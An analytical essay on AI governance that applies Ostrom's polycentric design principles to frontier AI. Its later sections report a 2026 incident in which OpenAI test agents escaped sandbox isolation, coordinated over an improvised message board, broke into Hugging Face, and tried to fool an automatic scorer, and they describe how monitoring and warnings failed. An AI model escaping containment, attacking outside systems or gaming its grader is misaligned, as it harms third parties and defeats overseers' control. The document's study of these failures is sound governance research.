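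AI developers disagree about how much authority states should give up. OpenAI wants federal law to override state laws on the same frontier risks once a comprehensive national framework exists. Under its plan, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would test the most capable models before release but could not block them. If the center missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

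Dario Amodei of Anthropic, quoted by Zvi, says a federal bill should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling". This is hard to reconcile with the pre-emption in the bill that, according to Charlie Bullock, Anthropic's lobbyists promoted. Members of Congress will learn more about a company's position from the text it lobbies for than from its essays.

### How far a state's law reaches

A state can regulate a developer based elsewhere if the developer does business in the state. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let stand a California law against selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the pork sold there came from other states. By the same reasoning, California could set conditions for selling an AI service to Californians. A court might still strike down a law that discriminated against companies from other states. The December 2025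 order told the Commerce Department to look for laws that burden interstate commerce.

A state with a larger market has more influence over developers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer earns $10 billion a year, of which 12 per cent comes from California and 0.2 per cent from Wyoming. If California adopted a safety rule that cost the developer $100 million a year, it would obey, because leaving would cost it $1.2 billion a year, but it would probably leave Wyoming over the same rule, because it earns only $20 million a year there.

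One large state can set the rule for everyone when it costs a lot to make different versions of a product for different states. A developer can easily show a warning only to users in California, but training a separate model for California would be expensive, so a Californian rule about training would in practice apply nationwide. This is the best argument for the White House's distinction between development and use. The rule might make people in Ohio safer, but they would live with it even though they cannot vote out the legislators who made it.

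California has little power over a developer that sells nothing there, such as a laboratory that uses its best model only for its own research or one that publishes weights from another state. California can punish a company with customers or property there, but it cannot keep published weights or a virus from crossing its border.

Harms that cross borders also weaken a state's motive to act. Suppose a safety rule would cost a state 10 in lost business and reduce expected harm across the country by 100, with the benefit spread in proportion to population. A state with 12 per cent of the population would gain 12 and might pass the rule. A state with 2 per cent would gain only 2 and would refuse, even though the country would be 90 better off. It might also advertise its lack of rules to attract laboratories that the larger state's rule had driven away. De Figueiredo and Weingast's shirking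 problem applies to AI safety much as it does to defence.

Fiefia would have the national government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states kept responsibility for fraud, deepfakes and children's safety. That division makes sense if Congress acts, but until it does, a large state's law is much better than nothing. A federal minimum would be better still, because it would bind the developers that small states have little reason to restrain. California could keep a stricter law in case federal officials stopped enforcing the minimum.

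## How polycentric governance works, and the evidence for it

Many Americans live under several local governments as well as the state and federal ones. A family near Los Angeles might have a city council, a county, a school district and a water district. In the 1950s, reformers who thought this wasteful wanted to merge the local bodies in each metropolitan area into one. The theory of polycentric governance grew out of a reply to them.

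### From Polanyi to the Ostroms

*Polycentricity* (1972), by the political scientist Vincent Ostrom, traces the term to *The Logic of Liberty* (1951), by the chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi. Polanyi distinguished two ways of organising people. In a directed order, one authority commands everyone else and, in the extreme case, could order one subordinate to destroy another. In a polycentric order, people act independently and adjust to each other within general rules. Polanyi applied the idea to markets and courts. Each judge decides cases independently, within the law, while taking account of other judges' decisions.

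Polanyi did not settle whether a whole government could work this way. Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren (1961), in *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas*, proposed that American cities and their suburbs already did. Critics called the many local governments a "crazy-quilt pattern" and wanted a single dominant centre, which the article called "Gargantua". Ostrom and colleagues argued that overlapping governments need not be wasteful, since agencies may offer similar but different services to different groups. The FBI, for example, does not necessarily duplicate the work of a town's police. But they claimed efficiency only for systems where the size of each government matched the reach of the service it provided, governments cooperated where they could all gain, and they had some way to resolve their conflicts.

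Some scholars dismissed this as a market theory of government, and others as a defence of the status quo. Vincent Ostrom rejected both descriptions in 1972 but admitted that the article had seriously neglected Polanyi's general rules. He now defined a polycentric political system as one in which many officials have limited, fairly independent powers to make, enforce and change legal relationships, and none has a final monopoly on force. He thought Hamilton and Madison had worked out how to build such a government without using the word "polycentric". He also warned that a single group could dominate all the independent offices, so the way leaders were chosen and coalitions formed had to be polycentric too. Levinson and Pildes later made much the same point about parties.

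Elinor Ostrom, who was married to Vincent, supplied most of the evidence. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she challenged the ecologist Garrett Hardin's 1968 argument that people who share a pasture will inevitably ruin it. Many readers had concluded from Hardin that only private ownership or government control could save a shared resource. But *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* points out that Hardin's pasture was open to anyone, whereas many real pastures, forests and fisheries belong to groups with their own rules. Elinor Ostrom showed that some of these groups had lasted for centuries and identified what the durable ones had in common. She won the Nobel prize in economics in 2009, and in her prize lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, she brought together her work on cities and on shared resources as polycentric governance.

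### How the parts fit together

A polycentric system is meant to assign each service to a body of the right size. As an invented example, suppose police patrols work best in towns of 20,000 people, where officers know the streets, but a crime laboratory costs $2 million a year however many people it serves. A town with its own laboratory would pay $100 per resident a year. If 50 such towns shared one, they would pay $2 per resident and could still run their own patrols. Also merging their police forces would save nothing more on the laboratory and might make the patrols worse.

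Towns can also buy services from each other. A small town that is unhappy with the patrols it buys from the county can hire a neighbouring town's police force instead. A neighbourhood inside a large city can't do this, because it has no council of its own to sign the contract. Unhappy residents can also move to another town, much as they can leave a state.

Dividing decisions among many towns can also make mistakes easier to spot and correct. If one authority sets policy for 50 towns and has a 10 per cent chance of choosing badly, all 50 suffer when it does. If each town chooses independently with the same chance of error, about five will choose badly. The average harm is the same at first, but the five can see that the other 45 are doing better and copy them if the towns all measure their results in the same way.

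This advantage disappears when the harm spreads. Elinor Ostrom's early research was on a groundwater basin on the California coast, where cities and private companies had pumped out so much water that the sea was seeping in. None of these water producers could keep its own part of the basin fresh just by pumping less. They met monthly in a private association, fought each other in court, and eventually went to the legislature and the voters to create a special district that would replenish the basin. The producers kept their separate water businesses, while the new district covered the whole area affected.

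Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* divides responsibility for AI in a similar way. Oncologists would govern its use in cancer medicine, and states would coordinate the security of frontier models' weights.

Shared rules limit what each body may do to the others, for example by forbidding a town to dump sewage upstream of its neighbour. Somebody has to enforce these rules, and Vincent Ostrom accepted that officials in any political system must therefore have powers that other people lack. In a polycentric system, those officials must also answer to the law, and no single body makes, enforces and changes all of it.

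Without working rules of this kind, a system is merely fragmented. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, describe how outsiders began to compete with traditional fishing communities at Chilika Lake in India in the 1990s. The groups had no easily accessible way to settle who could fish there. In 1999 the conflict turned violent, and four community members were shot. The national government then stepped in to mediate, without clear success.

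### Small and large police forces

The case for merging police forces rested on economies of scale, the idea that a larger force can provide the same service more cheaply. In the 1970s, Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues tested this by comparing small departments with large, centralised ones that served similar neighbourhoods. They studied Indianapolis, Chicago and St Louis, and other researchers repeated the work in Grand Rapids and Nashville. They used several measures of performance and found no case in which the large department did better overall.

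They also studied 80 metropolitan areas and found that two police departments rarely provided the same service to the same residents. The most efficient departments in areas with many forces got more from their resources than the most efficient departments in areas with few. For radio communications and crime laboratories, however, efficiency was higher where a few producers served everyone. These findings suggest that the best size depends on the service, which fits the theory better than it fits a simple preference for small governments.

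Comparing similar neighbourhoods helps answer the objection that suburbs are easier to police than cities. But nobody assigned neighbourhoods to departments at random, and people who choose to live in a small town may differ from city residents in ways the researchers did not measure. Efficiency also doesn't capture fairness, since a small force might please its own residents by harassing visitors from the next town. The studies are good evidence against the claim that merging police forces generally improves them, but they don't show that breaking up an existing large force would help.

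### Fisheries and irrigation systems

In the 1980s, Elinor Ostrom's group at Indiana University turned to studying shared natural resources. Researchers in several disciplines had already written hundreds of case studies but had recorded different information. The group read or screened more than 500 and found enough information to compare 44 groups of inshore fishers and 47 irrigation systems.

No government managed any of the fishing groups. Thirty-three had informal rules about who could fish where and how, and the other 11 had no organisation at all. Among the irrigation systems, 18 of the 25 run by farmers performed well. For government-run systems, Ostrom reported a success rate of 40 per cent but also a count of seven out of 12, which is 58 per cent. If the count is right, the difference between farmer-run and government-run systems could be due to chance. The safer conclusion is that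 farmers can often run an irrigation system well, which Hardin's readers had thought impossible.

The self-organised groups all had rules about who could use the resource and how much they could take, and they all monitored their members and punished offenders. None used the punishment that theorists often assume, in which a single breach ends cooperation for good. De Figueiredo and Weingast's model of federalism relies on that threat, so it may overstate how easily cooperation breaks down. Communication also helped in laboratory experiments, where anonymous participants overused a shared resource but did better once the researchers let them talk to each other.

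Ostrom had hoped to find the specific rules that led to success, but she gave up because the rules varied too much from place to place. The cases contained 27 different rules about who could use a resource and 112 about how much, when or where they could take it. So she looked for more general features of the systems that lasted, which she called design principles.

### The eight principles on one ditch

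Farmers in the Taos Valley of New Mexico share and run irrigation ditches known as acequias, which Cox and colleagues use to illustrate several of the principles.

1. The resource and the group entitled to use it have clear boundaries. Everyone knows which 40 farms may take water and where their ditch begins and ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and people's benefits are in proportion to their contributions. In Taos, members with more land receive more water but also owe more towards the ditch's upkeep. In a drought, the acequias change the rule so that every member has enough to survive.
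3. Most people affected by the rules can help to change them. If the farmers start growing a thirstier crop, they can vote for more frequent turns.
4. Monitors watch both the users and the resource, and they answer to the users. Taos farmers irrigate one section of land at a time before moving to the next, so neighbours can easily see who is taking water.
5. Penalties start small and increase for serious or repeated offences. A farmer who opens a gate early might pay a small fine the first time and lose a whole turn the third time.
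6. People can settle disputes quickly and cheaply. Taos communities have long used outside courts for conflicts with each other, and court agreements more than a century old still underlie the way they share water.
7. Outside governments respect the users' right to make their own rules. The farmers would have little reason to agree on a timetable if a state official rewrote it every spring.
8. If the resource belongs to a larger system, people govern it in several layers. The 40 farms decide whose turn it is, and a council for the whole river decides how much water each ditch receives.

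Valencia, in Spain, has such layers. Cosmos Institute explains that farmers' associations allocate the water within each canal, and a water tribunal resolves disputes between communities. The tribunal has met outside the city's cathedral every Thursday for at least five centuries.

### How well the principles held up

Ostrom derived her principles from cases she already knew, so they needed testing on others. Cox and colleagues collected 91 later studies and rated their support for the principles from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.73, but the nine purely theoretical studies averaged only 2.33, so much of the criticism came from papers that presented no new field evidence.

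They then recorded, for each of 77 cases, whether each principle was present and whether the community had managed its resource successfully over the long term. The totals differ because few cases had information on every principle. The table divides three of the principles into two parts each, as they did.

| Principle | Successes where present | Successes where absent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear group of users | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
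| 1. Clear boundaries of the resource | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| 2. Rules that suit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| 2. Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| 3. Users help to change the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
| 4. Active monitoring | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| 4. Monitors answer to the users | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| 5. Graduated penalties | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| 6. Cheap, quick dispute settlement | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
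| 7. Right to make their own rules | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| 8. Several layers of governance | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

For each principle, success was more common in the cases where it was present. The difference was largest for proportional benefits, rules that suit local conditions and monitors who answer to the users, although only five cases lacked rules that suited local conditions. Support was weakest for layered governance, the principle closest to polycentric governance, and it was the only one that was not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. So the review offers better evidence for how a single community should govern itself than for how communities should be linked.

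Even the strong associations may exaggerate the effect of the principles. Cox and colleagues relied on what the original researchers had written, and a researcher who knows that a fishery has flourished may look harder for signs of good rules. They also worked at Indiana University, Ostrom's institution, and thanked her for her comments. To limit bias, they had two people rate studies and kept the lower rating when they disagreed, but they did not do this for every case.

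The condition of a resource can also affect how people govern it. A study of 95 community forests in India found that those with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards when their forests were already in trouble. In other places, people's dependence on each other may lead them to cooperate, which may produce both the good rules and the healthy resource. Singleton and Taylor, two of Ostrom's critics, argued that her successful cases were all communities of "mutually vulnerable actors". Cox and colleagues agree that the principles are incomplete and that they make success more likely without guaranteeing it.

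They did not test the principles on large systems. They think it plausible that proportional benefits, dispute settlement and layered governance would help at higher levels, but their evidence comes from villages and valleys, which are very different from frontier AI.

### What the critics say

Coordination gets harder as more parties take part. If every town in a group negotiates a separate agreement with every other, 10 towns need 45 agreements and 50 towns need 1,225. Cosmos Institute raises the problem of coordination for proposals to replace corporate AI with small models owned by communities. Somebody would have to pay for the computers, set technical standards and settle disputes over data, and the institute doubts that communities could arrange this by voluntary agreement. A joint body would reduce the 1,225 agreements to 50, one for each town, but the towns would then have to keep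 control of it, which may be as hard as controlling a metropolitan government.

Residents may also struggle to tell whom to blame. If the tap water is unsafe, the town can blame the county that supplies it, the county can blame the state that inspects it, and the state can blame the federal government that sets the standard. A single metropolitan government would be easy to identify, but voters who cared mainly about water would have to judge it on schools, roads and police too. The towns could avoid much of the confusion by naming one body as accountable for each service, regardless of who provides it.

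Small units are easier to capture, as Madison argued about small republics. A few large landowners could control the meetings of a ditch with 40 members. Cox and colleagues report concerns that powerful local people or outside officials sometimes take over arrangements that look participatory, and Cosmos Institute adds that the people who attend such meetings are not a random sample of those affected. The best protection is a right of appeal to a larger body that the local faction does not control. Cosmos Institute sees this benefit in Alexis de Tocqueville's account of nineteenth-century America, where people belonged to many associations and could appeal from one authority to another.

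Inequality is harder for local governments to fix. Suppose two towns both tax property at 1 per cent, but one has $200,000 of property per resident and the other has $50,000. The first raises $2,000 per resident and the second only $500. Poor residents can't easily move to the richer town, which may use its planning rules to keep them out. A state could give the poorer town a grant and let it decide how to spend the money. This is a good solution if the grant is unconditional, but whoever pays it can threaten to withdraw it, as the federal government did with broadband money for states that had passed AI laws.

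*Empirical research on polycentric governance*, which includes a systematic review, finds that polycentric systems have produced both good and bad results. One would expect this if results depend on whether the shared rules, monitoring and courts work.

### How a polycentric system decays

A system that once worked can decay even if no one attacks it or changes its formal structure, for example when members stop supporting something they all use. Suppose five water districts share a testing laboratory that costs $100,000 a year, and each pays $20,000. The laboratory is worth $60,000, $45,000, $30,000, $24,000 and $18,000 to them, or $177,000 in total. The district that gains only $18,000 is paying more than it gains, so it leaves. The other four must now pay $25,000 each, so the district that gains $24,000 leaves too. The cost per district rises to about $33,000, then $50,000, then $100,000,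 and each increase drives out another district until the laboratory closes.

All five districts would have stayed if each had paid in proportion to its benefit, at about 56 cents for every dollar gained. This is one reason the second design principle matters. The principle would not be easy to apply, because each district would want to understate its gains.

Ordinary contracts can also give one member power over the rest. A town that closes its police department and buys patrols from the county may save money, and at first it can credibly threaten to reopen the department. Ten years later it has no officers, cars or station, so the county can raise the price. If most towns have done the same, the county effectively runs the area's police, although every council still signs its own contract. Without anybody planning it, the county has gained the kind of dominance that Vincent Ostrom said a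 polycentric system must prevent.

Monitors may stop answering to the people they protect when someone else pays them. Cox and colleagues compare two forests in Nepal. At Jylachitti, households paid for two guards and supervised their work. At Dhulikhel, local authorities paid the guards, the users did not supervise them, and people were beginning to cut too much timber. A community that accepted a government's offer to pay its guards might save money but lose its ability to hold them accountable.

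Prosperity can weaken cooperation as well. Research on 48 irrigation communities in southern India found less cooperation in those with closer links to towns and markets. A farmer who can earn a living in the city has less to lose if the neighbours cut off the water, so rules that worked when everyone depended on irrigation may fail once only half the members do.

The same governance structure can perform very differently in different places. Local, state and federal bodies share responsibility for drinking water in both New York City and Flint, Michigan. New York's system became an international model of collaboration. In Flint, a state-appointed manager had taken over the elected council's powers by 2014, when the city began drawing water from the Flint River. The city didn't treat the water to stop its pipes from corroding, and lead got into the supply. State and federal regulators both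 had the authority to intervene but acted far too late.

The separate bodies' recent actions reveal more about this than an organisation chart would. Useful questions include whether any town has changed its supplier, whether a monitor has reported a powerful member, and whether the tribunal has ever ruled against one.

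## Do Ostrom's conditions hold for frontier AI?

The farmers of Taos can see the water they share running past their fields, but it is less obvious what AI developers share with each other and with everyone else. There are at least three plausible answers, and different people would be in charge of the rules under each.

### What the commons might be

Elinor Ostrom developed her principles for common-pool resources such as fisheries. Keeping people out of a fishery is difficult, and a fish that one boat catches is no longer available to others.

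Safety from catastrophic AI accidents differs from irrigation water because developers don't take it out in units, and one person's safety doesn't use up anyone else's. Developers either help provide safety or put everyone's at risk at once. Most of the people an accident could harm have never trained a model, so a commons run by everyone affected would have billions of members.

Public trust in AI behaves more like a fishery. A developer draws on that trust when it asks a hospital to rely on a model the hospital can't inspect, and an accident at one company may make customers wary of the others. The developers would manage this shared resource. They are few and depend on each other's conduct, much like the villagers in Ostrom's successful cases. But they might protect trust in ways that harm the public, because concealing an accident may preserve trust until somebody finds out. Concealment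 doesn't protect a fishery in this way, since a hidden catch still depletes it. Monitors who answered only to developers would therefore have a reason to keep quiet about accidents.

The third candidate is the stock of openly shared models, data and tests. Copying a dataset takes nothing from anyone, but *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* argues that the labour of checking, documenting and hosting it is limited, so people can still exhaust or neglect it. Tests also become less useful once developers train models on the answers. One example is BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters that an open scientific collaboration trained on a public supercomputer. Its contributors formed a recognisable community, as a village does. The leading closed models are not part of this commons, though, and Cosmos Institute concedes that no number of nested institutions can undo the concentration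 of frontier development in a few laboratories.

| | Safety from catastrophe | Public trust in AI | Shared models and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one party's use leave less for others? | No, but one accident can harm everyone | Yes, when an accident damages trust | Copying doesn't, but upkeep takes scarce work |
| Who should count as a member? | Everyone at risk | Developers, with the public as a check on them | Contributors and users |
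| Which principles matter most? | A say for those affected, monitoring, layers of governance | Clear membership, monitoring, penalties | Clear membership, fair shares of the work, a say in the rules |

Safety is the most important test of Ostrom's eight principles because it is the hardest of the three to govern and losing it would do the most harm.

### Members, costs and votes

Frontier developers are almost as easy to list as the farms on an irrigation ditch, but the list omits people who run published weights and everyone an accident might harm. Legal boundaries can also leave out risky uses. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents and secure their systems. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, those duties begin only when a developer places a model on the market.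 A company could therefore use a more dangerous model internally without being subject to them.

Ostrom's second principle, that contributions should match benefits, holds less well. A developer with a riskier model owes no matching payment to the people who bear the risk. During an OpenAI test, the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts openly shared models and data. Hugging Face's staff worked "around the clock" to respond, SecurityBrief UK reported, so part of the burden of OpenAI's test fell on them.

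The people affected have little say in the rules either. Chatham House, a British think tank, observes that outside China's state-directed laboratories, private companies make the most consequential decisions about AI development. American and European voters can at least elect legislators who might regulate those companies, but a nurse in Nairobi can't, although a worldwide accident would affect her just as much. There is no obvious way to give her a vote on how OpenAI isolates its test systems, which is a reason to doubt that Ostrom's third principle can work at this scale.

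### Who noticed the Hugging Face intrusion

An unusually well-documented test of the fourth principle, monitoring, came in July 2026. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) can exploit known flaws in computer programs. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and unable to communicate with each other. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents nevertheless exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a server that OpenAI provided for installing software. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended and were looking for a way to fool the automatic scorer. An estimated 30 to 40 per cent of ExploitGym's tasks have this fault.

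OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's own announcement show who noticed what.

| Date in 2026 | Warning or discovery | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet | Training and testing continued |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
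| 5 July | An outage led staff to find that agents had taken control of the software server | OpenAI took the server offline, blocked some routes and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that AI agents had broken into its systems earlier that week | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity | OpenAI investigated and began shutting the test down |
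| 20 July | The two companies compared stolen credentials | OpenAI told Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible, and told the public the next day |

Hugging Face was therefore the first to detect and disclose the break-in. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) correctly attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents, but Hugging Face did not yet know whose they were. Each company had half of the evidence, and Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

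OpenAI had noticed its agents breaking out three times before the attack. Its report says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the message board. More monitors might not have helped, because the warnings were not reaching people who understood them and could stop the tests. OpenAI was also not using the automated review from its commercial products on these agents. It later ran that review on records of the incident and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

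### What the outside reviewers could see

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and joined them as a METR contractor. The two organisations produced one joint report, although news reports sometimes mention reviews by METR and Redwood.

The three reviewers spent six days at OpenAI. They read the agents' messages, interviewed nine researchers and analysed about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. At first, OpenAI gave them only about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. It supplied a much fuller set after the reviewers pointed out the gaps. The reviewers then traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the transcripts, and concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95 per cent of the activity on the main message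 board. This was real monitoring, and the reviewers could check some of what OpenAI told them.

But OpenAI decided which period they would study. It could remove non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note. They could not run the research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, because OpenAI had blocked access to it. They also did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its planned repairs or how the behaviour arose in training. The Next Web reports OpenAI's finding that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. That may be the most important cause of the incident, and the public has only OpenAI's account of it.

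METR had asked for more. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the access METR thinks outside investigators need, including the ability to run the models involved and search the training data. METR wants this for the worst incidents at every developer. Its May survey of four large companies had already documented 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

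The reviewers took no payment from OpenAI, but they used about $400,000 of its free computing credits. They disclose that concern about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. Unlike monitors who answer to a resource's users, they needed the goodwill of the company they were monitoring. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* on the forum LessWrong proposed a law to compel access for serious incidents, modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes.

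The review also had a possible common-cause failure. The three reviewers had far too much text to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models that had taken part in the attack. They found that it made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. They did not catch it lying but could not rule that out. A second analysis with another developer's model would have been a useful check, though OpenAI might have objected to sharing its transcripts with a competitor's model.

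### Penalties, disputes and self-rule

Europe comes closest to the graduated penalties of Ostrom's fifth principle. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can request information, evaluate a model, order a developer to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could therefore punish a late report lightly and a repeated, dangerous breach severely. In the United States, Alabama's attorney general has sent OpenAI a subpoena over the intrusion, and 15 states have told it to preserve documents. Those steps may lead to penalties, but they do not set a scale of penalties in advance.

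In *From Firms to Computation*, Harré (2025) formally explains why such penalties might work. He treats Ostrom's principles as rules that change incentives inside a company, for human staff and AI agents alike. His main tool is the Price equation, which splits a change in average performance into the effect of competition between groups and the effect of competition within them. Suppose two equally large firms score 10 and 6 for following safety rules. If the first grows by 20 per cent and the second shrinks by 20 per cent, the weighted average rises from 8 to 8.4. But if agents that break the rules also gain influence inside each firm, and this lowers the average by 0.5, the average falls by 0.1 overall. Penalties help by making rule-breaking less successful within each firm.

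OpenAI's training seems to have done the reverse when it rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. Harré's equations show how institutional rules could counteract this, and he proposes principles for designing such rules, but his work isn't evidence that graduated penalties have made any frontier model safer. Small first penalties also suit a missed report better than the release of a dangerous model, after which a developer may not get a second chance to behave well.

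Frontier AI has no equivalent of Valencia's weekly water tribunal for settling disputes. OpenAI and Hugging Face exchanged evidence within a day, but both wanted to contain the attack. If they had disagreed about who should pay for the damage, they would have needed a private settlement or a lawsuit. OpenAI and the reviewers also had to negotiate the wording of redactions, with no outside referee to decide whether something was really a trade secret.

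Ostrom's seventh principle protects a group's freedom to make its own rules, and developers already have much of that freedom. Most of them write their own safety policies, and Chatham House says that the US government prefers to shield the industry from regulation. Other groups have less freedom. When federal officials try to override state AI laws, they challenge the right of those states' residents to make rules for themselves. The principle also works badly on its own. Ostrom's farmers had monitors, penalties and a shared need for water as well as autonomy, and a developer that has only autonomy is unregulated.

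### Authorities that overlap

Frontier AI has plenty of bodies that could form the layers of governance in Ostrom's eighth principle.

| Authority | What it can do | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Request information, evaluate models, impose fines, restrict a model's sale in the EU | Many duties begin only when a model reaches the market |
| UK AI Security Institute | Test models and study their risks | Needs developers' agreement for access |
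| US federal agencies | Investigate crimes and test models by agreement | Have no general power to license training or release |
| US state attorneys general | Demand documents and sue | Usually act after the harm |
| Private evaluators, such as METR | Examine models and records | Developers set the terms of access |
| US-China channel | Exchange information about AI incidents | Cannot compel either government |

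Gasser, in *Navigating AI Governance as a Normative Field*, calls AI governance polycentric in Ostrom's sense, because many centres have overlapping responsibilities and none has final authority. That describes the table well, but it does not establish that the centres take account of each other. Gasser's examples of what he calls cross-pollination are better evidence of this. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, worked with the US standards agency NIST on a catalogue of AI tools and metrics, while American and European officials drafted a common vocabulary. He wrote while Executive Order 14110 was still in force, so some of the American arrangements he describes have since ended.

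METR also links several of the authorities. The Decoder reports that METR belongs to a consortium run by NIST, works with the UK institute and gives technical support to the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. A method that METR creates while working with one developer can therefore reach three governments, and METR's mistakes can spread the same way if all three come to depend on it.

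The Hugging Face case suggests that the authorities mostly coexist. Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible, but the two companies identified the agents through their exchange with each other. European reporting duties may not have covered the main research model, which OpenAI never intended to release. They might have covered GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on the market and accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents. Several authorities demanded information afterwards, but OpenAI's staff made the decisions alone during the weeks of warnings.

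Computer security provides a better example of mutual adjustment. On 6 July OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the compromised server software, about the flaw OpenAI's agents had exploited, so that JFrog could fix it for every customer. Security researchers have an established procedure for such reports, and a public numbering system lets everyone refer to the same flaw. OpenAI did not tell the public until 21 July that its agents had been attacking systems outside their tests. A similar procedure for reporting dangerous behaviour by AI agents could have alerted other developers much sooner. Wijk and colleagues note that other companies' agents have improvised message boards too.

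Money and rivalry make closer links difficult. Chatham House points out that Britain's initial two-year commitment of £100 million to its institute is less than major laboratories spend in a week. It also argues that the United States sees no reason to restrain its industry by treaty, and that China cannot accept inspections that expose confidential weights. It wrote this before the United States announced the channel with China in September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. It will be real adjustment if either government uses the channel to warn the other about a dangerous behaviour and the other changes its own tests, but not if they only hold regular meetings.

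The marks below apply each principle to safety and then to shared models and data.

| Principle | Safety from catastrophe | Main evidence on safety | Shared models and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries | Partly met | Developers are known, but EU duties can miss internal models (The Next Web) | Met |
| 2. Suitable rules, proportional benefits | Unmet | Hugging Face bore costs of OpenAI's test (SecurityBrief UK) | Partly met |
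| 3. A say for those affected | Unmet | Companies make the main decisions privately (Chatham House) | Partly met |
| 4. Accountable monitoring | Partly met | Outsiders saw the transcripts on OpenAI's terms (Wijk and colleagues) | Partly met |
| 5. Graduated penalties | Partly met | Fines exist in Europe, but duties can miss internal models (The Next Web) | Unmet |
| 6. Cheap, quick dispute settlement | Unmet | OpenAI and its reviewers had to negotiate redactions themselves (Wijk and colleagues) | Partly met |
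| 7. Right to self-rule | Partly met | Developers have it, but US states face federal challenges (Chatham House) | Met |
| 8. Linked layers | Partly met | Bodies share some methods and terms (Gasser) | Met |

The last column is based on descriptions in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*. BLOOM had clear membership, and open-source software has layers ranging from single projects to international standards bodies. However, such communities can do little to rule-breakers except exclude them, and the richest companies benefit most from tests that volunteers maintain. The article sorts published examples into a taxonomy and shows that Ostrom's categories fit them. Unlike Cox and colleagues' work on fisheries and forests, it does not measure whether projects that satisfy more of the principles last longer.

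### When the first failure may be the last

A town that chooses a bad policy can copy a better one from its neighbours only if someone is still able to correct the mistake. An AI system that helped spread an engineered disease might harm every town at once. One of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, giving a personal view in Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

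Supporters of polycentric governance can reply that varied overseers find errors sooner, while the errors are still small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fault keeps causing failures until somebody fixes it. Each failure has a probability *q* of being irreversible. After each reversible failure, overseers find and fix the fault with probability *f*. The chance *P* that irreversible harm comes before the repair satisfies:

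*P* = *q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *f*)*P*

The first term covers an irreversible first failure. The second covers a reversible failure that nobody fixes, after which the same risk starts again. Solving for *P* gives:

*P* = *q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)*f*)

If *q* is 2 per cent and a single overseer has a 25 per cent chance of fixing the fault each time, *P* is about 7.5 per cent. Three independent overseers would raise *f* to about 58 per cent and cut *P* to 3.4 per cent, but if the three shared every blind spot, *P* would stay at 7.5 per cent. Ten independent overseers would cut it to 2.1 per cent. Adding more overseers who learn only from failures cannot bring *P* below 2 per cent, because they cannot prevent the first failure.

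Both sides are therefore partly right, and they disagree mainly about *q* and *f*. Nobody can estimate *q* well, because no AI accident has yet caused irreversible harm worldwide. The damage at Hugging Face was largely repairable, since companies can replace credentials and rebuild servers. But AI agents did defeat controls that their developer had trusted, which makes a larger accident more plausible, though it doesn't establish how likely one is.

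There is more evidence on *f*, and it is mixed. Hugging Face detected the attack within days, and its separate records helped to identify the source, which supports the case for varied overseers. But an overseer raises *f* only if somebody acts on its warning, and at OpenAI, seeing a failure did not lead to an adequate repair, even inside one company with a strong incentive to learn. Its agents first reached the internet through the software server in May and were doing so again by a different route in July.

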